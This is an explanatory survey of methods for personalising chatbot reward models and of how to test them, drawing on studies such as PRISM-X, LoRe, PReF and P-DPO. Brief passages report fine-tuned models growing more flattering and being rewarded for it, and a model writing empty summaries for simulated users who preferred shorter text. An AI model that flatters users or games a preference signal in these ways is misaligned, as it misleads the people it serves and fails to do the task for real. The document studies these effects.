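The personas may be too general to help much. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona matched what a PRISM user had said they wanted from a chatbot. It found a match for 56% of the best model's personas when the statement came from the persona's own user, but for 46% to 47% when it came from a random user.

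Another danger is overfitting, which means learning accidents of the data instead of a lasting pattern. With three of a user's comparisons set aside for checking, a set of worthless explanations has a one in eight chance of predicting all three. With ten independent sets of worthless explanations, the chance that at least one predicts all three is 74% (1 − 0.875¹⁰).

### How much a written profile keeps

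*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information is lost when a description of a rater's values replaces the rater's past ratings. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro read some of a rater's past ratings and wrote a short profile of the values that might explain them. The researchers then trained a smaller model to predict the rater's other ratings from the profile.

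The study measured information as the reduction in the prediction penalty compared with knowing nothing about the rater. If the penalty were 0.69 with no information, 0.62 with the rater's past ratings and 0.64 with the profile, the profile would preserve 0.05 / 0.07, or 71%, of the information in the past ratings. On the four largest datasets, profiles preserved more than 70%. Demographics added little except in a survey of political opinions, where party and ideology predict a lot. The PRISM results were too noisy to show much because they came from only about 8,000 comparisons.

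Some datasets needed very few profiles. Sorting the DICES raters into two groups, each with one shared profile, preserved 60% of the usable information. One profile described a high tolerance for offensive language and the other a sensitivity to potential harm. Eight groups did about as well as a separate profile for each rater. When the researchers used four groups, the groups cut across demographic categories. A developer could therefore store a group number instead of a personal profile, which would reveal less about each person.

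Users can read a profile and correct it, which they can't do with a list of numbers. But a profile is a guess, since different values can lead to the same ratings. Someone who gives low scores to replies about vaccines may distrust vaccines, or may distrust chatbots that give medical advice. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that people may not want a system to infer their values, and suggest letting them write their own profile, perhaps through an interview.

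### A new profile for each question

One person may want short answers while driving and long ones at home. P-GenRM is designed to allow for this by writing a new persona for each prompt. It is a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment before it gives a score. P-GenRM reads some of the user's past choices, describes what this user probably wants in this situation, lists weighted criteria, and scores each response against them.

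Zhang and colleagues trained the model in three stages. They first trained it to imitate assessments written by o3. They then used reinforcement learning, with one reward for predicting the user's choice and a smaller one for covering the preferences the user had stated. Finally, they trained it on data with a growing share of difficult cases.

The version of P-GenRM built on Llama 3.1 8B predicted 72.7% of real choices on Chatbot Arena and 65.3% on PRISM. An ordinary reward model of the same size, trained on pooled data, scored 67.2% and 63.3%. Unlike the ordinary model, P-GenRM also reasons before scoring, so personal information may not explain the whole gap.

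P-GenRM can also use the preferences of similar users. It sorts users into 50 clusters, which the paper calls prototypes, and finds the people in a user's cluster with the closest preferences. It then scores each response several times from the user's own history and several times from those people's histories, and combines the averages.

| Assessments from the user's history | Assessments from similar users | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
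|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 0 | 8 | 66.9% | 57.7% |
| 16 | 8 | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 | 16 | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 32 | 0 | 75.6% | 67.7% |

Similar users were a poor substitute for the user's own history, and giving them too much weight cancelled the benefit. The best combination of the two was barely better than 32 assessments from the user's history alone. Its main advantage is that it needs only 24 assessments, though that is still far more work than running an ordinary reward model once.

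### A few numbers per user

Reward factorisation replaces the written profile with a short list of weights. It assumes that a few base rewards, shared by everyone, can describe what people like, and that users differ only in how much each base reward matters to them:

$$r_u(x, y) = \sum_{j} w_{uj}\, \phi_j(x, y)$$

Here $r_u(x, y)$ is user $u$'s reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\phi_j$ is base reward $j$, and $w_{uj}$ is the weight that user $u$ gives it.

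Suppose there are two base rewards, one for detail and one for warmth. Response A scores 2 for detail and 0 for warmth, and response B scores 0.5 and 1.5. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives A a reward of 1.6 (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0) and B a reward of 0.7 (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5). The difference is 0.9, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 71% chance that this user prefers A. For a user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the rewards are 0.4 and 1.3, and the chance is 29%. A user with the average of these weights, 0.5 and 0.5, would give both responses a reward of 1 and have no preference.

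*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing reward model, which turns each prompt and response into 4,096 numbers before its last layer combines them into one score. LoRe replaces that layer with one that gives a separate score for each base reward. It learns the new layer and every user's weights together, from comparisons marked with the user's identity, so nobody has to define qualities such as detail or warmth in advance.

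The solution isn't unique, because doubling a base reward and halving everyone's weight on it changes no predictions. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training could give very different results from one run to the next. Their method, PReF, reduces this problem by starting from a rough solution, calculated from a table of who preferred which response, and by penalising large weights.

LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. PReF allows negative weights, so it can represent someone who dislikes what most people like. To represent such a person, LoRe needs a separate base reward for the opposite taste.

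### Estimating a newcomer's weights

Once the base rewards are fixed, a new user needs only a handful of numbers. PReF finds the weights $w$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \log \sigma(w \cdot d_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $d_i$ is the list of base rewards for the response the user preferred in comparison $i$, minus the list for the other response. The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty. The second discourages large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best answer that a computer can find quickly.

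In the example, the weights add up to 1, so the only unknown is the weight $w$ on detail. The chance of preferring A to B is $\sigma(3w - 1.5)$. If a newcomer judges ten pairs like this one and chooses the more detailed response seven times, the best estimate of $w$ is 0.78. But its standard error is about 0.23, so this person could easily be an average user with a weight of 0.5.

Fewer answers can produce more extreme estimates. If someone chooses the detailed response three times out of three, the best fit is a weight of 1 on detail, as if warmth didn't matter to them. Adding a penalty of $5(w - 0.5)^2$ pulls the estimate towards the average user, reducing it to 0.77.

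Some questions reveal more than others. Suppose response C scores 2 and 1, and response D scores 1 and 0. C's reward is higher by exactly 1 for every user, so the answer reveals nothing about the weights. In general, one comparison provides this much information about $w$:

$$p(1-p)(d_1 - d_2)^2$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance of either answer, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the differences between the two responses in detail and in warmth. For someone who might have either preference, comparing A with B provides 2.25 units and comparing C with D provides none. A pair with twice the contrast of A and B provides 9 units. The best questions therefore offer a sharp trade-off between detail and warmth, where the developer can't predict which response the person will choose.

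With more base rewards, PReF looks for the pair with the largest value of

$$d^\top H^{-1} d$$

where the matrix $H$ records how much earlier answers have revealed about each combination of weights. The value is high if the pair tests a trade-off that earlier questions missed. PReF can also steer a language model to write a suitable pair. Choosing questions this way took 15 answers to match the performance of more than 40 random questions. However, a new user may not enjoy judging 15 pairs of replies to questions they never asked.

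### What the factorisation studies found

Most of PReF's tests used simulated users, because the method needs many people to judge the same pairs and PRISM has almost no such overlap. The researchers had language models play PRISM participants, which gave each prompt 50 judgements. They also tested the method with 28 volunteers, who each chose between two replies 30 times. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights, and the last 15 compared a personalised reply with GPT-4o's ordinary one. Volunteers preferred the personalised reply 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

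This shows that base rewards learned from simulated users can be useful to real people, but not how much of the gain came from personalisation. The comparison was with GPT-4o's usual reply rather than one adjusted to what the volunteers liked on average, so some of the changes may have pleased nearly everyone.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on real choices. On PRISM, it predicted 71% of the choices of 643 people who had not taken part in training, using about four examples from each, compared with 61% for a model trained on pooled data. On a set of Reddit summaries, LoRe had 50 examples from each new person but scored only 66.7%, compared with 64.3% for the pooled model. Surprisingly, the gain was much larger with four examples than with 50. The two datasets differ in many ways, and PRISM's raters may have more varied tastes, but the larger gain needs confirmation.

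With 40 answers per user, PReF gained little from using more than six base rewards. Each extra one can capture a finer difference between people, but it also adds a weight to estimate. No mixture of base rewards can represent a taste that was absent from the training population.

Developers can partly inspect the weights by looking at which responses score highest and lowest on each base reward. GPT-4 labelled some of PReF's base rewards "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". But the simulated users had preferences of this kind, so base rewards for real people may be harder to name.

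### A vector inferred from examples

Variational preference learning, or VPL, doesn't fit weights to each newcomer. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train two networks together. An encoder reads some of a user's comparisons and estimates a hidden vector $z$ that stands for whatever makes this user different. A reward model then scores responses using $z$ as an extra input. Training maximises

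$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_u)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w, z) - r(x, y_l, z)\big)\right] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $D_u$ is the user's set of comparisons, and $q(z \mid D_u)$ is the encoder's estimate, given as a range of likely vectors. The first part rewards the model for predicting that the user prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The second part is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from $p(z)$, a standard bell curve that is the same for every user. This penalty discourages the encoder from memorising each user.

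The encoder produces a vector for a new user from a few comparisons, without further training. A wider estimate is more uncertain, so a developer can use the width to choose the next question.

Poddar and colleagues report that their method predicts preferences on language tasks 10% to 25% better than existing methods. These tasks used constructed types of user with conflicting preferences, and such types are easier to tell apart than real people.

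The reward model can also learn to ignore the vector. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports this in VPL and gives two likely causes. Noisy choices make the vector unreliable early in training, and the text of the prompt and response is often enough to predict most choices without it. The system then behaves like an ordinary pooled reward model, even though it still produces a vector for each user.

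To detect the problem, Kim and Kim created an imaginary opposite of each user by reversing every choice, then ran the encoder on both. If the two vectors are the same, they contain no information about what the user prefers. In a toy task about pets, one Llama model produced roughly opposite vectors for opposite users, while a larger one produced the same vector for both. Kim and Kim's remedy adds a penalty during training unless the two vectors point in opposite directions. They report that this reduced the problem and improved predictions. Any developer who uses inferred vectors could run the same test before claiming that a system is personalised.

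### Prototypes and ideal points

PAL, a method from 2024, also places users in a space of preferences, but it builds each user from a few prototypes that everyone shares. As Bose and colleagues describe it, each user's ideal point is a weighted mixture of the prototypes, and PAL predicts that the user will prefer whichever response is closer to that point.

Suppose one prototype's ideal answer is 50 words long and another's is 300. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has an ideal length of 100 words (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 300). Reward factorisation can't easily represent this preference if one of its base rewards is brevity, because a user who gives brevity a positive weight will always prefer a shorter answer.

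Fitting the model to a new person requires only a weight for each prototype, but its predictions can be wrong if the prototypes don't fit new people. In LoRe's tests on PRISM, PAL correctly predicted 70.8% of choices by people in the training data but only 59% of choices by new people, slightly below the pooled model.

### Learned vectors inside the language model

The methods so far mostly personalise a score, but Personalised DPO (P-DPO) changes the language model itself. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives each user a short series of vectors, called soft tokens, which the software places in front of the prompt. They work like invented words whose meaning the model learns from the user's choices. *PRISM-X* used ten soft tokens per user.

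Training adjusts the user vectors and the language model together to reduce this penalty:

$$-\alpha \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_w^{u}}{q_w} - \beta \log \frac{p_l^{u}}{q_l}\right) - (1-\alpha) \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_w^{0}}{q_w} - \beta \log \frac{p_l^{0}}{q_l}\right)$$

Each half is the ordinary DPO penalty. The superscript $u$ marks the model's probabilities when it is given user $u$'s vectors, and the superscript 0 marks those when it is given a generic user's vectors. Every comparison therefore trains both the vectors of the person who made it and those of the generic user. $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two halves, and Li and colleagues set it to 0.5 in their simulations.

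P-DPO gives someone with no ratings the generic user's vectors, which reflect what users have in common, so the model behaves much as it would after standard DPO. A newcomer can add written instructions, but P-DPO doesn't learn from their choices until the developer retrains it. The developer might avoid full retraining by freezing the language model and fitting only the newcomer's vectors, as LoRe does with its weights.

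Storing separate vectors for everyone takes a lot of space. In the Llama model that *PRISM-X* used, each soft token contains 4,096 numbers, so ten of them contain 40,960. For 1,500 users, that makes about 61 million numbers. P-DPO can instead build each user's vectors from a shared bank:

$$e_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk} V_k$$

Here $V_k$ is entry $k$ in the bank, and $w_{uk}$ is the weight of that entry for user $u$. With ten entries, each user needs only ten numbers, and the total for 1,500 users falls to about 425,000 numbers. Sharing the bank also helps people with few ratings, because everyone's ratings train it.

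### What P-DPO learned from its users

Li and colleagues first tested P-DPO on ten simulated users, seven of whom always preferred the longer of two summaries and three the shorter. The model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the other three. The researchers count this as a success, because an empty reply is the best possible one for somebody who always prefers the shorter text. But a real person who likes short answers still wants an answer, and the result is a warning that comparisons show the direction of a preference but not its limit.

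In a second simulation, six users had preferences about expertise, detail and style. GPT-4 judged that P-DPO's replies suited them better than standard DPO's about 91% of the time. P-DPO also won 70% of comparisons with a model that had the user's preferences in its prompt.

The third test used PRISM's real ratings, but GPT-4o judged the new replies while playing the part of each user. P-DPO won 62% to 66% of its contests with standard DPO. With only 76 contests, the margin of error is about 11 points, and ties counted as wins for both sides. Half of the 20 users were new to the model, so it had no personal vectors for them. In *PRISM-X*, real people later judged models trained on their own ratings, and they liked P-DPO only slightly more than standard DPO on pooled data.

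### Storage, inspection and deletion

| Personal part | Data needed from the user | Stored for each user | Can the user inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | None for demographics or instructions, and about 5 to 15 comparisons for a profile | A short text | Yes, and edit it |
| Weights on base rewards | About 10 to 20 comparisons | Often fewer than ten numbers | Partly, if the base rewards have clear labels |
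| Inferred vector | A few comparisons | A vector, or the comparisons that produce it | No |
| Learned vectors in the language model | Ratings collected before training | From about ten numbers to about 41,000 | No |

Storing the information takes little space in every case, but the computation needed to use it varies. The demographic prompts in *PRISM-X* averaged 175 tokens and the longer profiles 581, which the model had to process along with the user's question. P-DPO added only ten tokens, but it requires the developer to train the language model, while a prompt works with a model that somebody else trained and runs.

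All four kinds of personal information are easy to delete, but the user's ratings may still have influenced the shared parts of the model. That doesn't happen if the developer used the ratings only to write a profile, or to set a new user's weights after finalising the base rewards.

### Confusing topic with taste

Every method here can mistake a preference about one subject for a preference about replies in general. Suppose someone mainly asks a chatbot about medication and always picks the more cautious reply. Most people might do the same for those questions. If the system records caution as this person's general preference, it will also hedge when they ask for a restaurant recommendation.

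More comparisons don't necessarily help a model fit a user. In Ryan and colleagues' selection from PRISM, the median user had 22 comparisons but only five conversations, which means many comparisons were about the same subject. A choice also doesn't show whether the user liked a reply for its content or its style.

One remedy is to have the shared part of the model account for as much as it can. Trained on everyone's data, the shared part can learn that people who ask about medication tend to want caution. The personal part then only has to represent how each user differs from others who ask similar questions. P-DPO's generic user encourages this separation but doesn't guarantee it, because the personal vectors train on the same comparisons.

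Another remedy is P-GenRM, which generates a separate persona for each prompt. With o3 as the judge, its prompting method correctly predicted 63.9% of choices on PRISM, compared with 58.5% for SynthesizeMe's fixed personas. On Chatbot Arena, the gap was only 1.4 points. Part of the larger gap on PRISM may come from its users' written statements of their preferences, which P-GenRM is designed to use.

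Developers can also have each user judge replies on several unrelated subjects and check whether a preference appears in more than one. If a user prefers cautious replies about medication, recipes and travel, that preference probably comes from the user rather than the subject.

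## Testing whether personalisation works

A developer can test a personalised model without recruiting anyone new by measuring how well it predicts people's real choices that were held out of training. However, the estimate for any one person is imprecise. If a model is right 65% of the time and someone has 20 held-out choices, the standard error of that person's score is about 11 percentage points. With 1,000 choices from many people, the margin of error is still about 3 points, which is larger than many reported gains. Testing two methods on the same choices makes the comparison more precise.

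People's inconsistency also keeps the highest possible accuracy below 100%. In the small repeat study in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people made the same choice again only 68% of the time. If they had a favourite in every pair and chose it 80% of the time, they would repeat their choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and a model that always predicted the favourite would be right 80% of the time. If they instead had a firm view on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, they would also repeat their choice 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5), but the best possible model would be right only 68% of the time. A score of 66% could therefore be close to the highest possible accuracy or well below it. To find out which, the developer has to show people the same pairs several times.

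### Compared with what?

A model can beat random guessing without any information about the individual, because people often agree. If 68% of people prefer the more accurate of two replies, a model that predicts that choice for everyone will be right 68% of the time. A fair test therefore compares a personalised model with a pooled baseline, which is a model trained on the same judgements without the raters' identities.

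Shenfeld and colleagues compared their method, PReF, with a pooled reward model and with a separate model for each user. When users had given fewer than ten answers, PReF scored 10% to 15% higher than the pooled model at predicting choices. The separate models did poorly.

The baseline must also be trained to work without personal information. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) shows this on a simpler task than predicting preferences: sorting news articles into 15 categories with the help of six articles from a user's history. Hiding the history from the trained model cut its accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, but a model trained without histories was only 2.3 points less accurate than the model with them. More than half of the apparent benefit therefore came from testing the first model without histories when it had always had them in training.

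### Giving the model someone else's data

Another check is to swap one person's history for another's. If accuracy stays the same, the model isn't using anything specific to the person. If accuracy falls, the cause may be the subject matter, because a stranger's history usually covers different topics.

Romanova and colleagues replaced users' histories with progressively more similar ones. Using a random user's history lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, and using a similar user's history lowered it by 3.6. Artificial histories, built from other people's articles to match the originals in category and wording, lowered it by only 0.9 points, so most of the 10.1-point drop had little to do with who the user was.

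*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes a related control for preferences. The paper's method predicts a rater's choices from examples of that rater's earlier judgements. The control compares the rater's actual choice with the predictions made for other raters of the same item. Predictions from the rater's own examples were more accurate, which suggests that the examples did more than show the model how the task worked.

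### New people and new replies

A model can score well on people in its training data and still fail on new people, as PAL did on PRISM. If the test reuses replies from the training data, a model can also score well by learning how popular each reply was.

Bose and colleagues separate these possibilities by dividing their data into four parts.

| Part of the data | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Choices by one set of people | Training the shared part of the model |
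| New response pairs judged by the same people | Testing whether the model learned those people's preferences |
| A few choices by newcomers | Estimating each newcomer's weights |
| New response pairs judged by the newcomers | Testing whether the method works for someone new |

In one of their simulations, each of 1,000 people in training judged replies to 45 prompts, and each of 1,000 newcomers supplied only nine.

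The news experiment shows why the last row matters. For users in the training data, the model did 3.2 points better with their own history than with a similar user's. For new users, it did 0.65 points better, with an uncertainty range of −1.1 to 2.2. The model may have learned to recognise familiar histories and recall how those users' articles were usually categorised.

Developers should put all the comparisons from a conversation in either the training data or the test data. If the comparisons are split between the two, the model can do well on the test by learning the conversation's subject rather than the user's preferences.

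### Who should judge new replies?

Held-out choices concern replies that already exist. When a personalised model writes new replies, researchers often use a language model to judge them. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that trained reward models and leading language models correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised replies. The human raters agreed only moderately with one another, and the paper concludes that the user should ideally be the judge.

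Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench Pro*, found that whether a reward model prefers personalised answers can depend on whether it is given the user's profile. They took 1,000 requests from users of a Chinese chatbot, all from conversations in which a user had given negative feedback. Seven AI assistants answered each request with and without a short profile of the user, which included details such as age group, region, education and how often the user liked or disliked replies. A reward model trained on real users' choices then compared the two answers. It preferred the unpersonalised answer 62.5% of the time without the profile and 54.8% of the time with it. Replacing the profile with a scrambled one removed 57% of that drop, so that share depended on having the right profile.

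Even the informed judge preferred the unpersonalised answer overall, perhaps because most assistants wrote shorter answers when they had a profile. The assistants that shortened their answers most lost most often. GPT-5.5 was the only one that did not consistently shorten its answers, and the only one whose personalised answers won for every type of user.

Results also varied widely between users. The judge preferred the personalised answer about 62% of the time for users who gave a lot of feedback or were mostly critical, but less than 40% of the time for the roughly two-thirds of users who gave little or no feedback. Profiles were more useful at the start of a conversation, where personalised answers won 50.2% of the time, compared with 41.2% once there were earlier messages to learn from.

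### A benchmark built from personal rubrics

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular person wants. It started with 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle or society from an existing dataset, each from a different user. Each question came with a rubric listing about five things the user wanted the answer to cover. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric and another that deliberately avoided it. A reward model passes if it gives the first answer the higher score.

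Five people who were not the original users checked the answers, and the researchers had the model rewrite those the checkers criticised. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers that followed the rubric averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 for personal fit, depending on the subject, while answers that avoided it averaged between 1.44 and 1.49. Ma and colleagues conclude that both kinds of answer had high general quality and differed mainly in personal fit. But the answers that avoided the rubric also scored 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness, so a model could pass some items just by choosing the more helpful answer.

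Gemini 3 Flash had the best result, 75.94% on lifestyle questions. It averaged 74.6% across the three subjects, though, unusually, it had also written the answers it judged. With the rubric in its prompt, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%, which shows that the items have clear answers for a judge that knows the criteria.

The researchers also trained several personalised methods on Chatbot Arena data, using two sizes of Llama model. The table shows their average accuracy across the three subjects, with and without a written description of the user. GPO is a method for learning preferences from a few examples, and the other methods appeared in the previous section.

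| Method | 3 billion parameters, no description | 3 billion, with description | 8 billion, no description | 8 billion, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3% | 67.1% | 60.2% | 59.9% |
| GPO | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |

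The ordinary reward model, which got no description of the user, scored highest. Adding a description raised scores in six of the ten comparisons and lowered them in the other four.

These scores are weak evidence of how the methods would perform with real rating histories. The benchmark has only one question per user, so no method could learn from a person's earlier choices. The researchers had to rebuild PAL, for example, so that it guessed a user's weights from text instead of learning them from that user's judgements. One question per user also can't show whether a model has found a preference that holds across questions.

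The main test, which produced the 75.94%, withholds the user's profile, so it measures how well a model can guess what someone wants from the question alone. Ma and colleagues explain that scores are well above 50% because many personal criteria overlap with ordinary good advice. Adding the raw profile to the prompt made existing reward models less accurate. A separate model that first turned the profile into a predicted rubric recovered the lost accuracy and often improved on the original score.

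Another limitation is that nobody in the benchmark chose between the two answers. A user who listed five criteria might still prefer an answer that met three of them and was easier to read. Language models also leave traces in their writing, and a simple classifier that counted only words such as "the" and "of" identified the intended answer up to 65% of the time, more often than several of the trained methods. Reward models' scores barely changed after another model paraphrased all the answers, so the reward models probably relied on more than wording.

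A benchmark is most useful if the reward models that score well on it also produce better chatbots. Ma and colleagues tested this by using six reward models to select a small language model's answers and to train the model. The benchmark's ranking of the six correlated at 0.26 with the quality of the selected answers and at 0.37 with the quality of the trained model. Both correlations were higher than those for two earlier benchmarks, but with only six models, correlations this small could easily arise by chance. The reward model with the lowest accuracy on the benchmark came second in both practical tests.

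### A blind trial with the original raters

The most direct test is to show people several replies without saying which one is personalised, and ask which they prefer. The researchers behind *PRISM-X* did this in September 2025, almost two years after the original study. They invited PRISM's participants back, and 530 people born in 52 countries took part. Each compared four models:

- the base model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, as Meta released it
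- the same model after pooled fine-tuning, which used standard DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings
- the same model after personalised fine-tuning, which used P-DPO and the participant's own learned vectors
- a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters and a prompt containing either the participant's demographics or a longer profile by GPT-4o.

Each participant had four conversations, one each about a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. Wellbeing was not one of PRISM's original conversation types, so it tested whether the results carried over to a new one. In each conversation, the participant wrote an opening message, saw a reply from each of the four models and picked a favourite. They then talked to all the models side by side for at least two minutes before ranking and scoring them. They also stated the most they would pay for a weekly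 subscription to each model, although they did not actually pay anything. For each conversation, the software shuffled the models' positions and gave them new labels.

| Model | Share of first choices | Rating compared with the base model (0 to 100 scale) | Weekly price compared with the base model | Average length of first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 | 355 characters |
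| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 | 355 characters |
| Base model | 22.0% | – | – | 306 characters |
| Personalised prompting | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 | 262 characters |

Fine-tuning on PRISM clearly improved ratings, but about three-quarters of the improvement came from pooled fine-tuning, which didn't depend on knowing the individual. The personal vectors added 1.46 points out of 100, a small difference but larger than chance would easily explain. When participants' first choice was one of the two fine-tuned models, they chose the personalised one about 53% of the time. That lead was borderline statistically significant, and the final rankings showed no detectable difference. Li and colleagues' earlier test with simulated PRISM users had suggested a larger gain.

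None of the four models used another participant's vectors as a control, so the 1.46 points could include some benefit of P-DPO's training that is unrelated to matching each person with their own vectors. All the participants were also in the training data, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work for new people.

Asking people which reply feels personalised isn't enough to show whether personalisation works. Participants picked the same reply as their favourite and as the most personalised 79.4% of the time. They may have recognised real personalisation and liked it, or assumed that a reply they liked must be personalised.

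### The effect of length

All the models were instructed to answer in about 50 words, but fine-tuning made the replies longer, and people tended to choose longer replies. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of a first choice by 1.57. The 93-character gap between the fine-tuned and prompted models would multiply the odds by about 1.5.

After the researchers adjusted for length, personalised prompting no longer did significantly worse than the base model in choices or rankings. Its short replies may therefore explain most of its apparent failure. The advantage of pooled fine-tuning shrank considerably, while personalised fine-tuning still did significantly better than the base model. Length can't explain the small gap between the two fine-tuned models, because their first replies had the same average length.

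The adjustment for length is imperfect because a longer reply may be better because it contains something useful, such as an example. The fine-tuned models also became more specific and more flattering, and participants rewarded both. A cleaner experiment would have made the models write replies of equal length.

### Why the personal part may have added so little

P-DPO had an average of only 49 scored replies per rater from which to learn what was distinctive about that person's preferences. An 8-billion-parameter model may also be too small to turn subtle differences in taste into noticeably different replies, and 50-word replies leave little room for such differences.

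A model fine-tuned on pooled data can also adapt to people indirectly, through the kinds of question they ask. If participants returned with the same interests and ways of writing, the model could give them some of what they wanted without data identifying them.

The researchers warn that their results for prompting may not apply to the strongest models, because they used small open models and did not try to find the best prompts. Even so, the richer profiles had an average rating of 59, compared with 52 for demographics alone and 65 for personalised fine-tuning.

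A session of less than an hour also can't show the effects of using a personalised chatbot for longer. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, ran a five-day trial at Google DeepMind with 992 people, who talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot had no memory between sessions, another's had summaries of earlier conversations, and a third's had a summary of a long survey the participant had completed. Repeated use changed people's sense of closeness to the chatbot, and their views of its competence and usefulness, more than personalisation did. Without the group whose chatbot had no memory, the researchers could have mistaken the effect of repeated use for the effect of personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information.

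### Replacing the participants with simulated users

*PRISM-X* repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. GPT-4o was given the participant's demographics, description of their values and instructions for how an AI should behave. In one version, it ranked the models after reading the participant's four conversations. In the other, it ranked them after holding its own conversations.

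On average, the simulation closely matched the human results, with a correlation in the four models' overall popularity of 0.99 in the first version and 0.98 in the second. But a correlation across four models can be very high even when the simulation gets a small but important difference wrong. In the version where simulated users read human conversations, they preferred pooled to personalised fine-tuning, the opposite of the human result on the experiment's main comparison.

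The simulated users were much worse at matching individuals. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Four models form six pairs, so

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, random ones average 0 and reversed ones score −1.

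| Compared with the participant's ranking | Average tau | Pairs in the same order | Correct favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user who held new conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| Simulated user who read the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| The participant's own scores | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |

The last row measures how consistent people are with themselves. Participants gave their scores and rankings in the same session, so they would probably be less consistent across different days.

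The odds in the human results imply that people ranked the personalised fine-tuned model first about a third of the time. Someone who knew that this model was popular, but nothing about the individual, could therefore have named it as the favourite every time and done about as well as the simulated users who held their own conversations.

The order in which models were listed affected simulated users far more than people. Simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the first model in their prompt best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2% of the time. Human participants ranked the model in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. The researchers had shuffled the order, so this bias largely cancelled out in the averages, but it still distorted individual rankings.

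Simulated users also had different conversations from real people. They often chose general policy questions such as universal basic income, while people also raised abortion, immigration and recent news. Simulated users wrote polished messages, repeated details from their profiles and agreed with the chatbot much more than people did. The models responded differently to them as a result, so a test with simulated users can give a wrong picture of how the chatbot behaves, as well as how people do.

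GPT-4o was already an old model when the study appeared, and training can improve a simulated judge. Hong and colleagues trained one and tested it on 800 real choices between two replies. It predicted 76.9% of them without a profile and 81.9% with one, close to the 82.7% average for ten paid annotators. The unmodified language models they tested scored between 55% and 65% without a profile. The profile helped the trained judge with choices that depended on style or long-term preferences, but not with those that depended on recognising the user's current situation or underlying need, which the conversation may have revealed.

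### People with unusual opinions

A personalised model can perform well on average but poorly for the people who most need it. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) investigated this using 46 datasets of people's ratings of English texts for qualities such as politeness, humour or hate. They trained 15 algorithms to predict individual ratings and tested them on 5% of the ratings in each dataset. Everyone in the test also had at least one rating in the training data.

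The researchers then compared the algorithms' errors for different people in the same dataset. They measured how many texts each person had rated and how often that person disagreed with others who had rated the same text. They also adjusted for the number of test ratings, because people with few ratings were less likely to appear in the test.

Algorithms made larger errors for people who disagreed more with others. Each additional standard deviation of disagreement raised the average squared error by 0.025 times the square of the rating range, which is 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 5 (0.025 × 4²). The finding held when the researchers left out each family of algorithms in turn.

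Some of this is unavoidable, since an algorithm that learns mostly from other people will do best for those who resemble them. Some frequent dissenters may also have been careless, and nobody can predict random answers. The study doesn't separate careless raters from people with unusual but settled opinions. If the algorithm fails the latter, that is a serious problem, because a pooled model already serves the majority and personalisation is supposed to help everyone else.

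The researchers expected errors to be larger for people with fewer ratings, but the effect was only 0.001 and could easily be chance. They suggest that people who withhold data may not get much worse predictions. The evidence is weak because the study compared people who had rated different numbers of texts, and those people may differ in many other ways. It never removed ratings from the same person. Many of the datasets concern judgements such as toxicity, so the result may not apply to choosing between chatbot replies. A developer could test the question directly by training on 5, 10, 20 and 40 choices from each person and measuring how the errors change.

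### A checklist for claims of success

- The baseline is a pooled model of the same size, trained on the same judgements.
- The gain is larger than its margin of error, and the developer has measured how consistently people repeat their own choices.
- Results for newcomers appear separately, with the number of judgements each newcomer had to supply.
- No conversation or pair of replies appears in both the training data and the test.
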